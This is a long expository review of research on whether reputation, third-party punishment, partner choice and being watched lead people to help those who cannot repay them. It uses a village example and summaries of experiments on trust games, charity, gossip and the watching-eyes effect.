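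Jordan and colleagues tested online whether people trust punishers more, and whether punishers deserve it. Participants could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money with a third person, and about 41% did. Another participant, who knew whether they had punished, then decided how much money to entrust to them. In 397 pairs, people sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers. The extra trust was justified, because the share punishers returned was 8 percentage points larger.

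When participants could also share money, only 30% punished. The extra trust that punishers received fell to 4 percentage points, and they were no more trustworthy than anyone else. People now paid far more attention to who had shared. This is good for Carol if it encourages neighbours to bring her vegetables, but it weakens the incentive to confront the man who took her garden. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, 2021) found a similar preference across 24 studies with more than 21,000 participants. Even people who were inclined to punish offenders preferred a partner who compensated victims to one who punished. The landowner would still keep his profit if others made up Carol's loss.

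The signal is less clear if Carol comes from another group. If Alice punishes a fellow villager for robbing a foreigner, observers might think she is fair to everyone, or that she is disloyal to her own people. Jordan and colleagues' participants were anonymous and had no group to be loyal to, so their results don't settle which impression observers would form.

People may also punish when they cannot impress anyone by doing so. Jordan and colleagues think moral outrage may be the immediate motive, even if its reputational rewards explain why people feel it. Someone who has learned to feel outrage at theft may feel it on Carol's behalf without considering whether defending her will bring in business.

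### Punishing when reputations are incomplete

In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Kim and Murase (2025) studied how punishment changes the donation game when reputations are not always available. A potential helper can help, refuse, or give up *α* to make the recipient lose *β*. The recipient's reputation is available with probability *q* and otherwise counts as unknown.

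Without punishment, helping is stable only if *qb* > *c*, as in Nowak and Sigmund's model. With it, a person known to be bad goes without *b* and loses *β* as well, so the condition becomes

*q*(*b* + *β*) > *c* and *q*(*b* + *β*) > *α*.

The second part is needed because punishing leaves the punisher worse off, so people must have a reason to do it. In this model, people who let a known offender off lose their good reputation, which deals with second-order free riding. Suppose helping takes 1 from the helper and gives 2 to the recipient, while punishing takes 0.5 from the punisher and 4 from the offender. Cooperation then requires reputations to be available more than half of the time without punishment, but only more than a sixth of the time with it.

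Whether punishment helps depends on the type of ignorance. If observers miss some acts but keep using the person's old reputation, punishment isn't needed, because each judgement lasts longer, which exactly makes up for judgements being rarer. Punishment helps when reputations fade to unknown. The stable norms then require people to help anyone whose reputation is unknown, which Kim and Murase compare to the legal principle of "innocent until proven guilty". This would protect many distant strangers, at least until somebody judged them.

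Carol's outcome depends on whether observers excuse her inability or count it as refusal. If they excuse it, her label stays good and anyone who refuses her risks losing 6 units instead of 2. If they count it as refusal, her label is almost always bad, so she receives 2 when her reputation is unavailable and loses 4 when it is available. Once *q* exceeds a third, this leaves her worse off than receiving no help at all, which was the worst observers could do to her without punishment. If observers know her reputation half of the time, for example, she loses 1 on average each time she needs help.

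Kim and Murase add that punishment works well only when people rarely have to carry it out. Where accidents often keep people from helping, punishment can leave the population worse off than if nobody cooperated. A community that refused to excuse its disabled members from helping would have to keep punishing them, which would leave everyone worse off without making any disabled member able to help.

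### Norms that punish kindness

A stable rule can be pointless, like the one about the foreman's horse, or harmful. Panchanathan and Boyd point out that their mechanism can sustain even a project that does the group more harm than good. In their example, the group could demand up to 18 units' worth of effort to drive foreigners away from the well, or forbid members to help Carol. Bob might care enough about Carol to give up 10 units to help her, but he would then lose another 18 when his neighbours shunned him. Vanderschraaf's labels of guilt and innocence would also deter kindness if sharing with an outsider made a person guilty.

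Kim and Murase's model allows even less room for kindness. They found five stable norms that use punishment. Under all five, anyone who neither helps nor punishes a person with a bad label gets a bad label too. Under four of them, so does anyone who helps that person. If the village labels all foreigners bad, Bob must hurt a foreign Carol to protect his reputation whenever her label is known and it is his turn to deal with her, unless he follows the one norm that would also let him help her.

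Seeing punishment may also change what people believe is right. *The source of punishment matters* (Chen, Zeng and Ma, 2020) compared people who saw an observer punish unfair sharing with people who saw the victim punish it. Those who saw the observer punish it were more convinced that unfair sharing was unusual and unacceptable, and then shared more themselves. The experiments concerned a norm of fairness, but a harmful norm could plausibly spread in the same way. Villagers who saw a respected neighbour punish Bob for helping a foreigner might conclude that Bob had done something wrong.

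Fear of revenge makes the harmful norm easier to enforce. Alice could be evicted if she punishes the landowner for robbing Carol, but the landowner has nothing to fear from Carol if he punishes her for failing to help. If people hold back from punishing mainly because the offender might retaliate, they will hold back least when the supposed offender is powerless.

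## Whether kindness to those who cannot repay wins partners

If Alice lends Bob her cart because he mended Carol's roof, she loses the use of it, and if she breaks the landowner's fence to punish him, she may lose her home. Choosing Bob as a business partner is different because Alice gains by choosing well. If his kindness to Carol suggests he would treat Alice well too, she has a selfish reason to prefer him, which gives him a selfish reason to be kind.

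Partner choice means choosing whom to deal with, rather than how to treat an existing partner. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, complain that researchers often confuse it with indirect reciprocity. In partner choice, the observer and the helper enter a relationship that benefits both, and the helper can accept an early loss if the relationship later makes up for it.

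Unlike image scoring, partner choice doesn't require anyone to refuse to help Carol. Alice can prefer Bob to Dave as a partner and still take Carol some soup. Roberts and colleagues think partner choice can explain charitable gifts but indirect reciprocity cannot, because a donor can't make a gift depend on whether the beneficiary has ever helped anyone.

### What a mended roof reveals

Mending Carol's roof, like punishing the landowner, can be a costly signal, an act in which someone gives up time, effort or money to convince others of a quality they cannot observe.

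Suppose Alice needs a partner to run a cider press, and both Bob and Dave want the job. Bob is honest, so the partnership would last for years and be worth 30 to him. Dave plans to cheat and would make 8 before Alice threw him out. Either man would give up 10 by spending a day working on Carol's roof. If Alice will only consider someone who has worked on the roof, Bob gains 20 overall by doing it. Dave would lose 2, so he doesn't do it.

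The signal works when doing the job means a loss of between 8 and 30. At a loss of 5, both men would do it and Alice would learn nothing, and at 35, neither would. Roberts and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a loss alone keeps a signal honest. Untrustworthy people must gain less from the act than trustworthy people do, or lose more by it. Both may be true here. If Bob is fond of Carol, a day on her roof may feel to him like a loss of 4, while to Dave it is still a loss of 10.

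Bob's fondness for Carol makes his kindness harder for Alice to interpret, though, because a man who would do anything for an old friend might still be a ruthless business partner. Alice needs to predict from his kindness how he will treat her, and Carol's weakness helps her do so. If Bob had mended the miller's roof, Alice would have learned little, since Dave would do the same for a man who could grind his corn cheaply. Helping Carol shows how Bob behaves towards somebody with nothing to offer, and Alice would be in that position herself if she had a stroke.

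According to Roberts and colleagues, people can reasonably infer future kindness from past kindness if others find it hard to change their ways. The inference is weaker if someone can choose to be kind just for an afternoon. Observers seem to be aware of this. Roberts and colleagues mention evidence that some people hide their good deeds or don't help when others are watching, and note that showy generosity can look calculated.

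### Choosing helpers and replacing friends

Letting helpers choose their recipients hurt people like Carol in Roberts's simulations, and choosing persisted. When agents could inherit a tendency either to choose or to accept whoever came along, about half were choosy, and cooperation averaged 88%.

Letting helpers choose their recipients also made the more careful assessment norms unnecessary. When the program assigned recipients at random, standing produced 85% cooperation, far more than image scoring, but the two norms did equally well when helpers could choose. This is discouraging for Carol, because an observer who can easily choose someone else has little reason to find out why she never helps.

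Someone who cannot repay help has more reason to expect it when people choose partners because they helped her. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, models how the availability of other partners affects a person's willingness to help a current partner, with and without an audience.

Suppose Bob and Frank trade favours. In each round Bob gives up 1 and receives 3, and there is a 50% chance of another round, so the arrangement lasts two rounds on average and is worth 4 to Bob. Then Frank falls ill. If Bob nurses him, the chance that Frank can continue trading rises from 50% to 75%. If Frank drops out, Bob has a chance *f* of trading with Alice instead, on the same terms.

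| Bob's chance *f* of replacing Frank | Most that Bob would give up to help in secret | Most that Bob would give up to help in public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

The figures follow from Barclay's formulas, which for this example reduce to 1 − *f* in secret and 3 + *f* in public. In secret, Bob helps only to keep Frank as a partner, which matters less to him if he can replace Frank. In public, refusing would also lose him Alice, which matters more if he has a good chance of needing her.

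The figures for the public case are based on Frank and Alice being certain to break with Bob if he refused. If they would do so less than half the time, the pattern reverses, and a ready supply of new partners makes Bob less generous in public too.

Barclay's model has no one like Carol in it, but it isn't hard to add her. She was never going to trade favours with Bob, so helping her in secret is worth nothing to him, however hard it is to find other partners. If Alice is watching, and Bob has no other partner, helping Carol is worth

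4 × (chance that he gets to deal with Alice) × (chance that she would reject him for refusing).

If both chances are 50%, he will give up as much as 1. He would give up nothing without the prospect of a new partner, so this kind of partner choice can only help Carol.

Frank used to be worth nursing for the favours he would do afterwards, but he can lose out now that Bob can replace him. Barclay relates this to the "Banker's Paradox", in which the people who most need help are the worst credit risks. Someone who becomes powerless through illness or age may therefore find that old friends still visit when others will hear about it but otherwise do much less.

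### Gifts to UNICEF and tips for a hairdresser

Charity is a good test of these ideas because its beneficiaries usually cannot repay the donor. In *Donors to charity gain in both indirect reciprocity and political reputation* (2002), Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck let group members give money to one another and also, in public, to UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. The children UNICEF helps could never give anything to the players, so they count as defectors in the terms of the donation game.

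Players who gave to UNICEF received more money from the other members of their group and did better when the group elected someone to represent its interests. The money fits indirect reciprocity, since members rewarded kindness to others at their own expense. The votes look more like partner choice, since a voter loses nothing by preferring a generous candidate and gains if generosity to children suggests the candidate will look after the group.

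This result, like the Japanese studies of how people judge refusals, suggests that people don't follow norms as strict as Stern Judging. Under that norm, the donors would have lost their good reputations if the other players had regarded the children as defectors. But few recipients attract as much sympathy as poor children, and UNICEF is well known. A player who gave the same amount to released prisoners might have won fewer votes.

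*Indirect Reciprocity and Charitable Giving* reports a field experiment in a Hamburg hair salon that tested whether customers would reward a hairdresser's good works. Over four months, the researcher compared ordinary tips with tips given while the hairdresser collected donations for a charity. Tips rose during the collections, but they were no higher when the hairdresser also donated before customers could.

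Customers therefore seem to have rewarded the hairdresser for collecting, which cost little, but not for the more expensive act of giving. This fits a little poorly with costly signaling theory, which would predict more credit for the sacrifice. Perhaps customers had already learned what they wanted to know from the collection. They had also already chosen their hairdresser, so the experiment measures gratitude better than partner choice.

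### Whether donors deserve the trust

Alice gains by preferring donors only if donors are better partners. Fehrler and Przepiorka (2016), in *Choosing a Partner for Social Exchange*, tested this with 148 participants. Some received 16 Swiss francs and could give 6 of those to Amnesty International, the Red Cross or Médecins Sans Frontières. Others, the senders, then decided how much of their own 16 francs to send to a donor or a non-donor, who could send money back. The experimenters tripled whatever came back, so a sender could profit by finding a trustworthy partner.

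When senders could choose a partner, 81% picked the donor, 15% picked the non-donor, and the rest were indifferent. Donors received 2.3 times as much as non-donors when pairs were random, but could expect 5.9 times as much when senders chose, mainly because so few senders picked non-donors.

Senders were mostly looking for a good partner, and rewarded the good deed itself only slightly. When pairing was random, they sent donors 3.82 francs more than non-donors. In a version where the recipient could send nothing back, the difference fell to 1.08 francs. Some of that was probably sympathy for donors having less money, since senders also gave 0.73 francs more to people who had started with 10 francs than to people who had started with 16. Trust seems to be a much stronger motive than gratitude on behalf of strangers, which suggests that partner choice could help Carol more than indirect reciprocity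 does.

Fehrler and Przepiorka also included recipients who never had the opportunity to donate. Senders entrusted an average of 5.41 francs to someone who had 16 francs because they had no chance to donate, but only 2.84 to someone who had 16 francs because they had declined. Senders evidently distinguished between people who couldn't give and people who chose not to. This is encouraging for Carol, although the senders knew who had been free to choose, and her neighbours may not know that about her.

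Senders' trust in donors was only weakly justified. When a sender gave non-donors 8 francs, they sent back an amount worth 6.24 francs after tripling. Donors sent back 1.09 francs more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result was similar when Fehrler and Przepiorka let people play for ten rounds, yet senders still kept choosing donors.

Donors may be somewhat more trustworthy than this suggests, because they had 6 francs less to send back and, as a share of what they had, returned about 50% more than non-donors. An earlier experiment by Fehrler and Przepiorka (2013) did find donors more trustworthy. Elfenbein and colleagues compared identical products offered by the same eBay sellers with and without a promise to give part of the price to charity. The promise raised sales and prices, especially for sellers with little customer feedback, and sellers who made such promises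 received fewer complaints. So giving to charity is probably a sign of trustworthiness, though perhaps a weaker one than the 81% assumed.

Donating didn't pay for itself, however. In the version with partner choice, donors could expect 4.46 francs more from senders than non-donors could, but the gift cost them 6. The eBay sellers didn't fully recover their donations either. A person who cared only about money would have kept the 6 francs, while one who valued the gift itself at 2 francs would have come out slightly ahead, so donating could signal which type a person was. Reputation covered about three quarters of the gift, and some concern for the beneficiaries had to make up the rest. If Carol's neighbours are in a similar position, partner choice can lead someone with a mild wish to help her to do a day's work for her, but it won't persuade someone who has no such wish.

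### Kindness at the expense of someone closer

Bob's kindness to Carol can also count against him if he owed help to someone closer to him. In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) asked Americans to judge people in short stories. In one, John helps a new neighbour carry her furniture. Some participants read that she was a stranger, and others that she was a cousin he hadn't seen in years. On a moral goodness scale from 1 to 7, people who helped a stranger scored 6.27, slightly higher than the 6.07 for people who helped a relative.

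When a stranger and a relative both needed help and there was time for only one, the order reversed, with people who helped the stranger scoring 4.91 and people who helped the relative scoring 5.35. The gap in trustworthiness ratings was larger and in the same direction. Helping a stranger instead of a relative was still rated better than helping nobody. McManus, Mason and Young (2021) found that the preference also applies between closer and more distant relatives, so people think less of someone who helps a cousin instead of a sibling.

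Participants thought that people owe more to their relatives, which explains both results. Helping a stranger earns extra credit because nobody had a right to expect it. Passing over a cousin breaks an expectation, and Alice might reasonably wonder whether Bob would do the same to her once they were partners. The preference reversed again when the helper's role required impartiality, as a professor's does with new students. A village nurse who gave Carol the same care she gave her own aunt would probably be more attractive as a partner.

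The judgement also depends on what Alice wants Bob for, because people prefer impartiality in a leader but not in a friend. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, described a grandmother who could spend her winnings on her grandson's car repairs or on mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. In another story, the choice was between cheering up a lonely mother and rebuilding houses after a flood. On a scale from 1 to 7, a woman who put the strangers first scored 5.05 as a potential friend, compared with 6.10 for one who put her family first. As a political leader, the woman who put strangers first scored higher, at 5.13 compared with 4.53. This fits the success of UNICEF's donors in winning votes.

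Evidence on whether people act on these opinions is mixed. When Everett and colleagues had 953 participants play a trust game, they sent almost exactly the same amount to partners who favoured strangers as to partners who favoured family. *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that participants gave less to impartial partners. Participants read about a firefighter who could save either his mother or a peace negotiator whose work might save many lives, and learned which of the two their partner would have saved. In a group project, they invested 51 of their 100 tokens with a partner who favoured the negotiator and 56 with one who favoured the mother. The gap was wider in two later trust experiments, where the partner who favoured the negotiator received 4.4 tokens out of ten in the first and 5.3 in the second, compared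 with 6.1 and 6.6 for the partner who favoured the mother. Participants thought the impartial partner was less warm but about as competent.

The stakes may explain the disagreement, since a mother in a fire needs help more urgently than a grandson needs his car. Xu and colleagues' participants, recruited in China, may also have felt a stronger duty to parents. In *Biased benevolence*, Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2021) likewise found that people cooperate less with someone who helps distant people at the expense of closer ones.

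Observers may be wrong to worry that impartial altruists make worse friends or relatives. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues (2024), in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, studied 59 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, along with each donor's closest friend or relative, and 71 comparison pairs. The donors were more likely to divide money evenly between someone close to them and someone distant, but Amormino and colleagues found no significant link between this impartiality and the quality of the donors' close relationships. A study of this size could have missed a small harm, but a large one seems unlikely.

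The donors' closest friends and relatives were also more impartial than other people's. Donors may have found companions who share their values, or kept only those who do. Bob may therefore not need the whole village to admire him for helping Carol, as long as he can find a partner like Alice who does. Such a partner is easier to find in a city, where he has more people to choose from, than in a small village.

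The objection about nearer duties is serious for most powerless parties. Bob can often help Carol without neglecting anyone because she lives next door, whereas a foreigner has to compete with everyone Bob knows for his help. These experiments concern human strangers, but a man who spent his evenings nursing injured foxes while his mother sat alone would probably not make a better impression.

### How much help a signal pays for

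Suppose that Carol's roof needs four days' work, which would cost Bob 40. The partnership with Alice is worth only 30 to him, so he won't finish the job to win it. But one day's work, at a cost of 10, is enough for Alice to distinguish him from Dave. Bob can then stop, leaving three quarters of the roof unrepaired.

Help need not be useful to work as a signal. Roberts and colleagues cite a model of courtship in which expensive but worthless gifts work well as signals, and experiments in which people contribute to a joint project even though their contribution makes no difference to it. They acknowledge that signalling theory doesn't explain why people should spend their money on kindness rather than on something merely wasteful. Bob might impress Alice just as much with a lavish feast. They suggest that signals may have developed from behaviour that observers already took as a sign of a cooperative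 person. If so, Bob will do whatever his neighbours admire, and they may come to admire restoring the church bells more than mending roofs.

Observers can also steer help away from those who need it most. *Does maximizing good make people look bad* reports seven studies of how people judge donors. Participants thought donors who weighed the cost-effectiveness of charities were less moral, and less desirable as partners, than donors who responded with empathy. People also anticipated this judgement, and when the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants were more likely to give to causes that aroused more empathy but did less good for the money.

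A selfish Bob who wants Alice as a partner would help someone she pities, where she can see him do it. Carol may get his help if she is well liked and her house faces the road. A bad-tempered man at the end of the lane could need the help more and get none. Partner choice gives people a reason to be kind when the kindness is visible, takes fairly little effort, and goes to someone observers already feel for. That reason disappears once the helper has made the right impression.

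Rivalry can increase how much help people give. If another honest man also wants the cider press, Bob may do a second day's work to outdo him, and in principle the two could keep outdoing each other until the effort cancels out the benefit of the partnership. Roberts and colleagues describe something like this on online fundraising pages, where men gave large donations to attractive female fundraisers after seeing that another man had done so. The beneficiaries got more money, but their need didn't depend on the fundraiser's looks or the size of the previous donation.

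## What changes when the observers have no power

Alice could reward Bob because she had a cart to lend and a cider press to share. Suppose Carol now moves to a home for people who cannot leave their beds, where Bob works alone at night. The other five residents see how he treats her and care a good deal, but they have nothing he wants and no way to hurt him. If Bob cares only about himself, it is hard to see why he would get up when Carol calls.

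If no observer can reward a self-interested agent or retaliate against it, now or later, or inform someone who can, the agent has nothing to gain or lose from its reputation, however many observers there are. This is the main objection to relying on reputation to protect the powerless.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny that its conditions hold. Weak observers might tell strong ones what they saw, or become strong themselves. Or Bob might not be purely self-interested. He may have acquired a habit of caring what others think of him, including the residents, even though their opinion can't hurt him.

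### Telling someone stronger

Suppose the owner of the home could dismiss Bob. Bob would lose 60 if dismissed, and he gains 10 by sleeping through his shift. If a complaint has a 50% chance of reaching the owner, who then has a 40% chance of dismissing him, his expected loss from sleeping is 0.5 × 0.4 × 60 = 12, so he stays awake. If the complaint has to go through the cook, who passes on half of what she hears, the expected loss falls to 6, and Bob sleeps.

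*Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2019) tested a short chain of this kind with 240 students at a Dutch university, in groups of three. One student, the giver, divided 100 units of money with a second, the recipient. A third student then decided how much money to entrust to the giver. In half the groups, the third student first saw the recipient's ratings of how trustworthy, friendly, considerate and generous the giver had been. Givers gave an average of 53 units when these ratings would reach the third student, and 43 when they would not.

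In half of the groups, recipients could also reject the offer, which left both sides with nothing. Offers averaged 52 units in those groups and 45 in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant with only 80 groups in all. So being able to tell someone else seems to have helped recipients at least as much as being able to reject the offer.

When the third students had the ratings, they entrusted 74 units to givers whose recipient had been unable to reject the offer and 58 to givers who had faced possible rejection. This was a good use of the ratings, because the first kind of giver returned 39% of the money they received and the second returned 23%. These results fit the idea that people reveal more about themselves when they deal with someone who has no power over them.

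People pass on this kind of information all the time. For *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues had 309 Dutch adults answer questions about gossip on their phones four times a day for ten days. The participants described more than 5,000 instances, according to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Gossip in everyday life is essential for cooperation*. They often gossiped about how cooperative someone was, in ways that made retaliation less likely. Listeners overwhelmingly believed what they heard. When their opinion of someone improved, they were more inclined to help that person and less inclined to avoid them.

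This is encouraging for the residents, but their situation is harder than most. With only six people in the home, Bob could easily guess who had complained. The owner might also be less ready to believe a confused old man than a colleague. Listeners who believe nearly everything will also believe false rumours, which weakens Bob's incentive to behave well because people may speak badly of him anyway.

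The complaint must also identify the right person. In *Concerns about reputation via gossip promote generous allocations in an economic game*, Piazza and Bering (2008) asked people to divide an endowment with an anonymous partner, and told half of them that the partner would discuss their decision with a third person. The threat of gossip made people significantly more generous only if they had first given the third person details that identified them. If an agency sent a different carer every night and the residents never learned anyone's name, a complaint might not harm the guilty carer.

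All of this is consistent with the objection. The residents' opinions matter to Bob only because the owner has power over him, and only if the owner would rather lose a night carer than leave Carol without help. Infants and animals cannot complain in words, so they need a witness to complain for them.

### Observers who may gain power later

People may still want to impress a weak observer if they expect to depend on that observer later. *When does gossip promote generosity?* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2015) compared listeners who would later have some power over the participant with listeners who never would. According to *Psst! Research Says that Gossip Can Make Us More Generous* (Center for Public Interest Communications, 2015), each participant divided 100 lottery tickets with a partner. Participants gave an average of 48 tickets if they believed the partner would describe their behaviour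 to the person they would play with next. They gave an average of 32 whether they believed the partner would tell someone in an unrelated study or could tell nobody.

The objection predicts exactly this. A listener on whom the participant would never depend did the partner no more good than having no listener.

In the experiment, though, participants knew that they would meet the listener, whereas Bob would have to guess whether he would. Suppose one resident, who is there with a broken hip, used to run the village shop and could refuse him credit worth 60 if she recovered and went back to it. If she were sure to remember his behaviour and act on it, he would stay awake for her benefit as long as her chance of recovery was more than one in six. If the chance of her acting on it were only 40%, her chance of recovery would have to exceed 42%.

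An observer who might become dangerous gives the strong a reason to behave well, but also a reason to keep that observer weak. The shopkeeper might recover, but Carol and the other four residents will never leave, so the shopkeeper's possible recovery helps them only if Bob has to be equally kind to everyone whenever she is watching. It may not even be good for the shopkeeper. Once she has seen Bob neglect Carol, he is better off if she never recovers, and he is the person looking after her.

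### Observers from another group

Most people can expect more from their own community than from outsiders. In 1999 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues built a theory on this, called bounded generalised reciprocity. According to the theory, people assume members of their own group will repay kindness shown to any other member. They therefore help fellow members almost automatically and guard their reputation within the group. They expect no such return from outsiders, so they care much less what outsiders think of them.

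If this is right, being watched should make people more generous only when the others involved belong to their own group. Romano, Balliet and Wu (*Unbounded indirect reciprocity*, 2017) tested this prediction in five online studies with about 2,800 participants. In the first four, they formed groups by telling participants that they tended to overestimate the number of dots in a picture. They ran the fifth with Republicans and Democrats on the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. The table shows the average number of tickets participants gave away out of 100.

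| Study | What put the participant's reputation at stake | Tickets given with reputation at stake | Tickets given otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Future partners would see the gift | 34.6 | 28.0 |
| 2 | Future partners would see the contribution to a common pool | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | The partner could tell the next partner, not just an unrelated person | 38.5 | 31.7 |
| 4 | The partner could tell eight people, including the next partner | 43.6 | 32.1 |
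| 5 | The partner could tell the next partner, in a study of political parties | 45.4 | 40.7 |

Reputation made people more generous in every study, and the effect never differed significantly between fellow members and outsiders. Participants did favour their own side. In the political study, for example, they gave 46 tickets to members of their own party and 40 to members of the other. But they were also more generous to opponents who could talk about them.

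These results count against the idea that people ignore opinions just because they come from outsiders. They are less encouraging for outsiders with no power, because the participant was about to play with the outsiders in these studies again. In the third study, giving fell by about 7 tickets when the listener was an unrelated person. A villager who never deals with the same foreigner twice may treat foreigners as Yamagishi's theory predicts, simply because they can do nothing for him.

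Group boundaries may also affect how observers judge what they see. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, divided 604 Japanese participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, people who had given money to a recipient or refused to. The recipient had either always or never given in the past five rounds.

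The recipient's record affected a giver's rating by about 6 points more when both people belonged to the participant's own group than when both belonged to the other group. For people who refused to give, group membership made no clear difference. Bob's neighbours may therefore give slightly more weight to whether Carol deserves his help than they would if Bob and Carol were both foreigners. But 6 points is a small difference, and no clear difference appeared when participants said whether they would give to these people themselves.

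Tateishi and Imada also note that earlier evidence on whom people try to impress is mixed. In one experiment, a picture of watching eyes made people kinder to members of their own group but not to outsiders. But several later experiments, including those by Romano and colleagues, found that concern for reputation works across groups.

### Helping when it cannot be rewarded

Wu, Balliet and Van Lange's experiments also support a different interpretation, that participants may simply have disliked looking selfish. The experiments measured how worried participants were about their reputation and how much they expected to gain from their next partner. The extra generosity was linked mainly to worry about reputation, and much less to expected gain, so most participants were probably not calculating as Bob does in these examples. Someone who dislikes looking selfish might behave well in front of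 bedridden residents too.

Participants gave no more when a stranger would hear about them than when nobody would, which suggests that they didn't simply dislike looking selfish to anyone at all. It seems more likely that people care about their reputation for its own sake, but mostly when they will depend on the audience. The effect was also stronger among people who generally put themselves first, and these are the people Carol most needs to worry about.

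Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, measured how much people still help when helping cannot be rewarded. Eighty students in Zurich played 80 rounds of a game in which helping took 6 points from the helper and gave the recipient 15. Potential helpers could see a student's last five decisions for half of the rounds, and the record was hidden for the rest. Engelmann and Fischbacher compare students with hidden records to visitors who stay in a small town long enough to hear the gossip but leave before any gossip about them can spread.

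When the recipient's record was visible, students helped 74% of the time if their own record was visible too, but only 37% of the time if it was hidden. Of the 80 students, 43 helped at least twice as often when their own record was visible, and 20 of those 43 never helped when it was hidden.

Many students managed their records with some care. Four acts of help out of five was the most profitable record and the most common. Students with visible records tended to help less often when they were above that level and more often when they were below it. The most strategic students also helped less in the last two rounds, when a good record was about to become worthless. Bob might likewise help less in the week before he leaves his job.

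The 37% is the more hopeful figure for Carol, since it shows that students still helped fairly often without any reward. They even helped 32% of the time when neither side's record was visible. But a habit of caring how one looks may not explain all of this helping. Some students may have been kind, or may have liked that helping created more points than it used up. Others may have wanted to impress the experimenters, who could see everything. Engelmann and Fischbacher mention earlier research in which people gave significantly less when even the experimenter could not tell who had given what.

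Students who rewarded recipients with good records but did little to manage their own also did badly, earning 31% less than the average for their session. Those who helped mainly when their own record was visible, and ignored the recipient's, earned 23% more than average. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that if successful types multiplied, this second type would soon drive out the others and eventually destroy cooperation.

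A habit of impressing everybody could still benefit people who couldn't tell which observers had power. Suppose one observer in five can do Bob 60 units of harm, and always will if he behaves badly. If he can't tell which one, behaving well in front of all of them loses him 10 units each time but saves him 12 on average. Over many generations, such a habit might become automatic. But Bob can see that the residents of the home are bedridden, so he would do better there without the habit.

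### Pictures of eyes and real observers

*Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers* (Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues, 2018) describes an evolutionary version of this idea. If our ancestors' reputations were constantly at stake, people may have evolved to respond automatically to any sign of an audience, even when they know nobody will find out what they did.

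A picture of a pair of eyes is a good test because it has no power over the people it faces. In 2005 Haley and Fessler reported that eye-like images made people more generous in a game they had been told was anonymous. Nettle et al. (2013) took this as a sign that the mind has automatic mechanisms for detecting another person's gaze and adjusting behaviour to it. In an experiment by Nettle's research group, people paid substantially more into an honesty box for coffee when the pictures on the wall showed eyes than when they showed flowers.

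Later studies have often failed to find the effect. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, found no evidence for it in two meta-analyses. Fradera (2016), in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity*, reports that one covered 26 experiments on how much people gave, and the other covered 27 on whether they gave anything, with nearly 20,000 participants.

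Other reviews are more positive. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) found that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35% across 15 experiments with 2,035 participants. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 216 results from 91 articles, covering both good and bad behaviour, and found a small effect. It estimated that if 30% of people would normally do the right thing, a picture of eyes would raise that to about 35%.

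Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, argues that the failures to replicate come mostly from laboratory games, where a picture of eyes can't add much because participants already feel that the experimenter is watching and many are generous anyway. He thinks the effect is more likely where few real people are around, nobody knows about the experiment and most people would normally misbehave. He cites donations in a Japanese tavern and a campaign against dog fouling, and says he knows of no failed replication under such conditions. However, Koornneef and colleagues had already found no effect on strangers' altruism outside the laboratory.

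Nettle's point about laboratories is reasonable, and his conditions describe Bob's night shift fairly well. But even the favourable results mostly concern small things, such as litter and the price of a cup of coffee, so they give little reason to think that a picture of eyes on the wall would get Bob out of bed several times a night.

*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers on whether people behave better when others can see them. The average correlation between being seen and behaving better was 0.14, where 0 means that being seen made no difference. It was 0.25 when participants' choices could affect how others treated them later in the experiment, and 0.12 when they could not.

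This is roughly what one would expect if leverage matters most but other things matter too. The evidence is less conclusive than the two figures suggest, because the difference was no longer significant when Bradley and colleagues considered several features of the studies together. Only repeated interaction still had a clear effect, and repetition is one of the things that gives observers leverage.

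One result in this review goes against the objection. Passive observers, who watched but did not play, had the largest effect, with a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was only 0.15 for fellow players, who could often do something in return. In one study, the passive observers stood directly behind the participants. Bradley and colleagues suggest that such close attention may have a strong effect in itself, or that participants feared meeting the observers again outside the laboratory.

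If close attention from observers is enough to restrain people, five residents lying awake a few feet from Bob might restrain him even though they can do nothing to him. If participants held back only because they feared meeting the observers later, the residents would not restrain Bob, because he will never meet them anywhere else. The figure comes from only 12 results, which don't show which explanation is right.

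Two later studies found that real observers had no effect. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* (2021), Rotella, Sparks and colleagues gave 355 Canadian students $10 to divide with another participant. Some saw eyes on their screens. Others wore numbered badges and knew that a whiteboard would later show everyone's decision next to their number. The students with badges felt more observed than those who decided in private, but neither they nor the students who saw the eyes gave more. The experiment had no second game in which anyone could reward or punish them.

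*Green when seen?* (Lange, Brick and Dewitte, 2020) tested whether observers affect a more demanding choice. Participants could either finish a tedious session sooner or save energy by reducing the time that a bank of lights stayed on. Real observers had no detectable effect on their choices. People may try to look good in front of powerless observers when it takes almost no effort, but there is little sign that they do so when it is inconvenient.

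### Cleaner fish

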